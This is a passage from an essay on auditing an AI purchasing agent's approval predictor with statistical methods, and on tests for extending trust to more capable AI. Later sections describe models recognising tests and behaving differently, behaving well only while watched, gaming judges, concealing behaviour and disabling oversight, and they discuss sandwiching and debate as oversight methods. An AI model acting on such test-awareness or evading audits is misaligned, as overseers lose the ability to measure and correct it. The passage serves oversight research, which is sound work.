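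The gain is small, equivalent to having about 275 audits instead of 200. With the predictions, the audits are needed only to measure how often owner and predictor disagree. But they disagree on 10% of purchases, which is a lot when owners reject only 16%. If the predictor had wrongly approved 2% and wrongly rejected 1%, the margin of error would fall from 4.3 points with audits alone to 2.5, as if the company had done about 620 audits. The gain is also larger when people's verdicts are more evenly split. If owners approved half of all purchases and the predictor had its original error rates, the margin would fall from 6.9 points to 4.4.

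A bad predictor can make the margin wider. If it had wrongly approved 14% and wrongly rejected 8%, the corrected estimate would still be 84%, but the margin would be 6.5 points, worse than ignoring the predictor. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the predictions a weight λ, which it chooses from the data:

estimate = average human verdict in the audits + λ × (average prediction over all cases − average prediction in the audits)

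A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 uses the audits alone. The best weight is close to 0 for the bad predictor and about 0.7 in the main example, where it reduces the margin to 4.2 points. With the best weight and a very large number of predictions, each audit is as informative as 1/(1 − ρ²) audits used alone, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and human verdicts. In the coffee example ρ is 0.58, so each audit is as informative as at most 1.5 audits used alone. If ρ were 0.9, the figure would be about 5.

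Real judges can be about as weak as the one in the example. In *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference*, Merad, Martinon and Raki (2026) used a leading language model to judge whether an AI assistant had behaved riskily in 568 conversations. The model flagged about 65.5% of them, while experts flagged 52.5%. The correlation between the model's judgments and the experts' was 0.59. They then hid all but 100 of the expert labels and repeated the test 1,000 times. The corrected ranges contained the true rate as often as they should have, but ranges based on the judge alone contained it much less often.

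Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proved in *Prediction-Powered Inference* that such ranges are valid even if the predictor is poor. The audited cases must be a random sample of the cases the company wants to know about, and the predictor must not have trained on them. The simple margins above also need at least about 50 audits. A company that checks every week and reacts to any bad result will eventually get a false alarm, so Merad and colleagues provide wider ranges that stay valid however often the company checks.

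The company can audit doubtful purchases more often than others, as Gooen considered, if every purchase has some chance of being audited and the company adjusts its calculation for the different chances.

Human error is harder to deal with. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) studies a similar use of audits and notes that it doesn't fully model mistakes in the human labels or changes in the kinds of cases. If owners approve purchases when tired that they would reject when rested, the corrected estimate will accurately measure what they approve when tired. The correction also applies only to the average, so it doesn't identify which of the other 9,800 verdicts are wrong, and a few very serious errors would barely change that average.

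### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Some decisions depend on individual verdicts, such as whether to refund a particular order. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, accept an AI judge's verdict only when its confidence meets a threshold, which they set using about 500 human verdicts. They start with a threshold close to 100% and lower it step by step. At each step, they count how often the verdicts that meet the threshold differ from people's and calculate how high the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be. They stop before that upper limit exceeds the rate they are willing to accept.

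For example, a company might accept disagreement on 15% of verdicts. If 20 of 200 confident verdicts differ from people's, the true rate could plausibly be about 13%, so the company can try a lower threshold. If 25 differ, it could be 16%, so that threshold is too low. The guarantee is

P(judge agrees with people, given confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where λ is the threshold and α is the accepted rate of disagreement. In the experiments it had to hold for at least 90% of the possible sets of human verdicts, which allows for an unlucky set.

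Models tend to overestimate how often people will agree with them. Jung and colleagues therefore show the model a few examples of one rater's choices before it judges, repeat this with up to five sets of examples, and average the results. Confidence is low when these simulated raters disagree. A cheap model judges first and passes the case to a stronger one if it isn't confident. If even the strongest model isn't confident, the system gives no verdict.

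On real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 85% agreement, the selective method gave a verdict in 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 trials. Choosing a threshold for GPT-4 that met the target on the human verdicts, without allowing for chance, met it in only 54% of trials. The cases without a verdict were also harder for people, who agreed with each other 82% of the time on those cases, compared with 90% on the rest.

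The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. It held when Jung and colleagues set the threshold on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others. An agent trained to please the judge would be a much harder test, because it would learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. The 85% is also an average over the accepted verdicts, so the mistakes could all involve one type of purchase. And if the company ignores the other 37% of cases instead of sending them to people, an agent that handles only the easy cases well will score well.

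### Replacing a human rater

People don't agree perfectly with each other, so it may be fairer to ask whether a model does as well as another person would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how closely that person and the model each match the remaining people. The model passes if it does well enough in at least half of these comparisons.

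The standard for "well enough" is lower because models are cheaper than people. Suppose that on 100 purchases the left-out person matches the others better than the model on 12, the model matches them better on 8, and the two are level on 80. The person is ahead by 4 percentage points. Calderon and colleagues allow the model a deficit of 10 points against crowdworkers and 20 against experts, because experts cost more. The deficit must be smaller than the limit by a statistically significant margin, so with these results the model would count as beating an expert but not a crowdworker. A model that passes is therefore good value, but it may still be somewhat worse than the person.

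On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models tested passed with some version of the instructions. The results could depend on fine details of the task. With images of skin lesions, for example, the models passed the test for colour but struggled with shape.

The test requires the same people to label all the items, but 11 of the 20 datasets in a later study did not meet this requirement. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes it. The revised test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks how much agreement falls. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. For example, if people's agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it may fall to 0.56.

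The study tested 18 models, including several released in 2026. The models passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset with standard instructions, and in 47% when each model could pass with any of up to five methods. The second figure is probably a little too high, because five attempts give a weak judge more chances to pass by luck. Every model that judged sentiment in restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on the datasets about persuasion and loneliness. On a set of images with known correct labels, 9 combinations of model and method were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of those passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

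Passing the test means little if people barely agree with each other. If their agreement is 0.10, replacing one of three labels with a random one would lower it to roughly 0.03, and the test allows a fall of up to 0.09. In simulations, random models began to pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

Both tests compare the model with human raters, so a mistake that people and the model share can go unnoticed. The tests can also hide a minority's views. If two thirds of raters like bulk orders and one third hate them, a model that always sides with the majority could pass easily. Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately, which requires at least three labels per item from every group.

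## What tests would justify trusting this with more capable AI?

A developer would need at least six tests. Passing them would justify trust only in the system tested, and only on the kinds of decision the tests covered. Whether that trust should extend to a more capable system is disputed, and testing can settle only part of the dispute.

| Test | Failure it would reveal | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
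| Predict the outcome of long deliberation | The machine is no better a guide than a hurried person | It is right more often where the two disagree |
| Predict unfamiliar kinds of decision | The predictor knows only routine cases | Accuracy holds up, or confidence falls with it |
| Audit the actions the system chose | The search has found the predictor's errors | People approve as much as predicted, even after a heavy search |
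| Let non-experts oversee and experts check | The system wins approval for harm its overseer can't see | Experts rate it about as highly as a system they oversaw themselves |
| Hide the forecast from some people | Forecasts come true because people saw them | People decide much the same either way |
| Count serious errors in a large sample | Disasters too rare to change the average | Enough audits with no such error |

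### Beating a person in a hurry

Christiano proposed a test in which someone decides quickly, people later think the same case through at length, and the developer checks whether the machine's answer or the quick decision came closer to their conclusion. In his Arbital essay, he suggests that systems might already be able to pass in simple settings.

Only the cases where the machine and the person disagree can show which is better. If they agree on 900 of 1,000 coffee orders, the owner has to deliberate over only the other 100, and should do so before seeing the machine's forecasts. The machine must be right on at least 61 of those 100 before luck is an unlikely explanation. If there were only ten disagreements, it would have to be right on at least nine.

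But a checker can do better than a tired person who has stopped reading and still do a poor job. So the owner should also review some of the cases where the checker and the person agreed, in case both were wrong.

The experiment with Elizabeth Van Nostrand was close to this test, but it used human forecasters instead of a machine. The better group of forecasters beat her quick estimates. The quick and slow answers that Evans and colleagues collected would also suit the test if they differed more.

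### Leaving out whole kinds of decision

Researchers often test a predictor on a random tenth of their data. A random tenth of an owner's orders closely resembles the rest, so a good score is weak evidence that the predictor would be accurate on the owner's first non-refundable bulk order. A harder test keeps whole blocks of data out of training, such as every non-refundable order, everything after 1 June, or every cancelled subscription, and then tests the predictor on them. Orders after 1 June would show whether it stays accurate when the owner's tastes change, and cancellations whether it can predict a kind of action missing from its training data.

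Suppose a predictor is right about 94% of ordinary orders and 70% of non-refundable ones. This is acceptable if its reported confidence on the non-refundable orders is also about 70%, because the agent can then ask the owner. It fails if it reports 94% confidence on both. Each block of test orders can be used only once, because a developer who sees the 70% result, adjusts the predictor and retests it on the same orders has in effect trained it on them.

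Researchers have run versions of this test on general predictors of human choices, including Oh and Gobet's models and Cross-Centaur, and the results were discouraging. Predicting one household's groceries is easier, but the developer would still have to show that their predictor can do it.

### Auditing what the system picked

Audits of random actions miss the overestimates that a search produces, so the developer also has to audit the actions the search selects. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidate actions, only ten audits of selected actions would measure the 2.3-point overestimate to within about half a point.

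The developer should audit the system at several levels of search, letting it choose among 10 candidates, then 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and asking people about the winners each time. In the earlier example with a rare flaw, a developer who stopped testing at 100 would have seen only improvement, though the winners were worthless at 10,000. It is safer to test far beyond the planned level and to use the system well below the point where real approval peaks. Training an agent towards higher predicted scores is also a kind of search, so the developer has to repeat the audits after each round.

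Gao and colleagues ran this test at scale, but with a reward model in place of people. With real people, the test would count a winner as a success even if they approved of it because it had misled them.

### Non-experts oversee, experts check

Someone who knows more than the overseers has to check whether a system is fooling them. Where such people exist, this is a practical way to approach the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed "sandwiching" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at a task and the other, the experts, more capable. The less capable group tries to get the model to do the task in a way the experts would judge correct. The experts and any data from them stay out of the process until the end.

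To test a system that acts on predicted approval, a developer could have people who know nothing about coffee storage rate an agent's proposals, with any help they like except an expert's. The developer then trains a predictor on their ratings, lets the agent act on it, and has professional roasters grade the results. The developer also trains a second agent on the roasters' ratings. The difference between the two agents' grades shows how much the overseers' ignorance worsens the results, and *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes measuring success in such experiments this way. The raters don't have to be real non-experts, since a developer can take people who know the subject and withhold time or facts from them.

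In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first trial in a simplified form. People answered multiple-choice questions, either from specialised exams or about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. They could chat with a language model that was often wrong.

| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
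|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers with no time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Individuals with the model closed 55% of the gap between people alone and experts on the exams, and 63% on the stories. The weighted vote's overconfidence is more worrying, because when it was 99% confident, the highest the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time on the exams and 88% on the stories. An overseer who is wrong this often when most confident can't be the last check on anything dangerous.

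The conditions also favored the participants. They learned the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not, and nobody had trained the model to mislead them. Each task had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded the best one, who had done so well unaided that they hardly needed the model. They don't think their results show that chatting with a model is enough to oversee more capable systems.

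Later trials have often used debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), early debates about reading passages often failed to make judges more accurate than simple baselines did. Later debates worked better after researchers trained the debaters to be persuasive, but that training could also teach them to persuade people of things that aren't true.

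The most recent trial, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested 507 people over five experiments. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer made no real difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). A weighted vote combining several judges' answers did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

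Carro and colleagues see this as support for debate, but human judges who had read the debate were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with only two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%. The results for AI judges are a particular problem for any scheme that replaces the person with a model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. That fall could be due to chance.

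The method also seems to work less well as the skill gap between the overseer and the AI system widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given skill gap, but every method's success rate fell as the overseen system grew stronger. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there was no known documented case as of October 2026 of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

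One commenter on Cotra's sandwiching proposal pointed out that business owners have faced the same problem with lawyers for centuries. The owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, but an owner who also knows the law usually gets a much better contract.

### Hiding the forecast

To measure whether a forecast changes the decision it predicts, a developer can randomly assign people to three groups. One group doesn't know that forecasts exist, another knows but never sees them, and the third sees each forecast before deciding. The difference between the first two groups shows the effect of knowing, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of seeing. Each person has to stay in the same group throughout, because someone who knows about the forecasts can't forget them before the next decision.

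The developer should decide beforehand how large an effect seeing a forecast may acceptably have on people's decisions. If decisions match the forecast 70% of the time when it is hidden and 80% when it is visible, about 300 decisions in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 1,250 decisions in each group, and more if a few people make most of them. A system that fails this test can still be useful, but its developer would have to measure accuracy only on hidden forecasts.

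Naito and Shirado's experiments and the Wisconsin bail trial each made one of these comparisons, and both found an effect. Detecting slower effects, such as owners getting used to whatever the agent buys, requires a longer trial in which some households' agents make forecasts for several months without acting on them.

### Counting rare disasters

A predictor could pass everything so far and still, once in 10,000 decisions, approve something terrible. To find out how many audits would rule that out, suppose the true rate of serious errors is p. The chance that n random audits find none is

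(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

This falls to 5% when pn = 3.0, so if n audits find no errors, a developer can say with 95% confidence that

p < 3/n

If 300 audits find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1% (the 95% upper bound under the statistical rule of three). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 audits without an error. If the system consults a human on 1 in 100,000 decisions, the rate Christiano uses as an illustration, it would have to make 3 billion decisions to produce that many audits.

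The company whose purchasing agents make a million decisions a day would need a little over eight years to finish the audits, with a person spending five hours a day on them. The result would apply only to a system that hadn't changed in that time, and developers replace their models far more often. A single owner who reviewed all of their agent's orders, at five a week, would need 115 years. Pooling audits across owners is the only realistic option, but the resulting average could hide a much higher error rate for a few of them.

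Even a system twice as good as required would probably fail this test. With a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, it would have only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 audits without an error. After one error, the developer would need about 47,000 audits in total to support the same claim. At a million decisions a day, an error rate just under 1 in 10,000 would still mean nearly 100 serious errors a day.

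### Auditing risky cases more often

Suppose 1% of the company's decisions are risky because the orders are large and non-refundable. Ten random audits a day would include a risky order about once every ten days, so checking 3,000 risky orders would take 82 years. If the company uses nine of its ten daily audits on risky orders, this would take 11 months. If it finds no errors, the error rate among risky orders is below 1 in 1,000, or at most ten errors a day.

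Once the company corrects for the unequal chances of an audit, an error found in an ordinary order counts nearly 900 times as much as one found in a risky order, because each audited ordinary order represents many more orders. The company also needs to identify risky orders without relying on the predictor. It can use price and refundability, but not the predictor's own estimate of danger, because the predictor would class as ordinary any dangers it can't recognise.

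Still, 11 months of this leaves only about 330 audits of ordinary orders. Even if they find no errors, the error rate among those orders could be nearly 1%. So the company needs some other reason to believe that ordinary orders can't do serious harm, such as a $20 spending limit enforced by the bank. A limit like that is often easier to arrange than 30,000 audits, though it is hard to think of an equivalent for an AI that does scientific research.

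### Errors the auditors miss

The rule of three bounds only the rate of errors that auditors notice. If they notice a fraction s of all errors, the bound on the total error rate becomes 3/(sn). If s were 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, 30,000 clean audits would put the error rate below about 1 in 1,360 instead of 1 in 10,000. An auditor with half an hour per case should do much better than a tester clicking through prompts, and a developer can estimate s by planting known errors in the audits. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes similar allowances in its guarantees, with one rate for how often a check passes a false claim and another for how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

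However, tests with known errors cover only the errors that somebody has thought of. If the auditors can't recognise a certain kind of harm at all, s is zero for that kind and no number of audits will reveal it. Sandwiching can expose such harms as long as the experts understand them. Once a system knows things that no expert knows, nobody can fill the experts' role in the test.

### When the system can recognise a test

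Audits are informative only if the system can't distinguish them from ordinary cases. Many current models often consider whether they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to a Chinese news report, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

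A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of testing appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic reported little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

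Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and telling it the wrong purpose made them worse. So a model that recognises a test may look safer or more dangerous than it is, and in either case the test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

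Random audits use real cases, which is a good reason to prefer them to staged tests wherever they are possible. If the developer records the system's decision before drawing the sample, an audited case is identical to any other at the moment of decision. But some of the most important situations, such as a chance to disable the company's oversight, may never have come up in ordinary work. The developer has to stage these to find out what the system would do, and staged situations are the ones a capable model is most likely to recognise as tests.

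### From weaker systems to stronger ones

A developer whose system passes all six tests may then build a more capable one. The case for extending trust gradually is that each new system is only a little more capable than the last, so the methods that worked before will probably work again. Cotra argues that if the same tools help several different groups of non-experts match experts in several fields, there is no particular reason for them to stop working when a model goes from slightly below the best experts to slightly above them. She also expects milder deception to appear before serious deception, so researchers could study it while the models are still too weak to do catastrophic damage.

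Some measurements suggest that developers can predict certain failures in advance. For example, Gao and colleagues' curve held for searches far larger than those they had fitted it to. If other failures also grow along smooth curves, developers can predict those too.

The opposing case is that some failures give no warning. A rare flaw in the predictor may do little harm until a system searches widely enough to find it, and more capable systems search more. A system might also behave well only because it can tell that people are testing it, and so pass every test in the table until it no longer needs to behave well. Cotra is very uncertain whether work on present models will help with this, and calls it a weakness of her proposal.

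Small risks also accumulate. If each new system has a 95% chance of keeping whatever made the last one trustworthy, the chance that ten in a row will do so is about 60%.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains both arguments. It cites experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. It also lists limitations of its analysis, including that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes.

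A developer can test part of the disagreement by using the results from three successive systems to predict a fourth system's result on each test, then running the tests. If the predictions are badly wrong, the developer has no basis for extending trust to the fourth system, even if it did better than predicted. This would catch many sudden changes in ability, but not a system that was concealing what it would do outside the tests.

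For decisions that people can check and reverse, gradually extending trust to more capable AI under audit seems reasonable, since a mistaken step does little harm and someone will probably notice. The argument is much weaker for decisions that can't be undone. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers the most extreme case, leaving AI systems to build their own successors and make strategic decisions with almost no human involvement. It says people may eventually have to do this because they won't be able to control sufficiently capable systems. It recommends handing over only to systems slightly more capable than the work requires, which would also keep them as close as possible to the last systems that people could still check.
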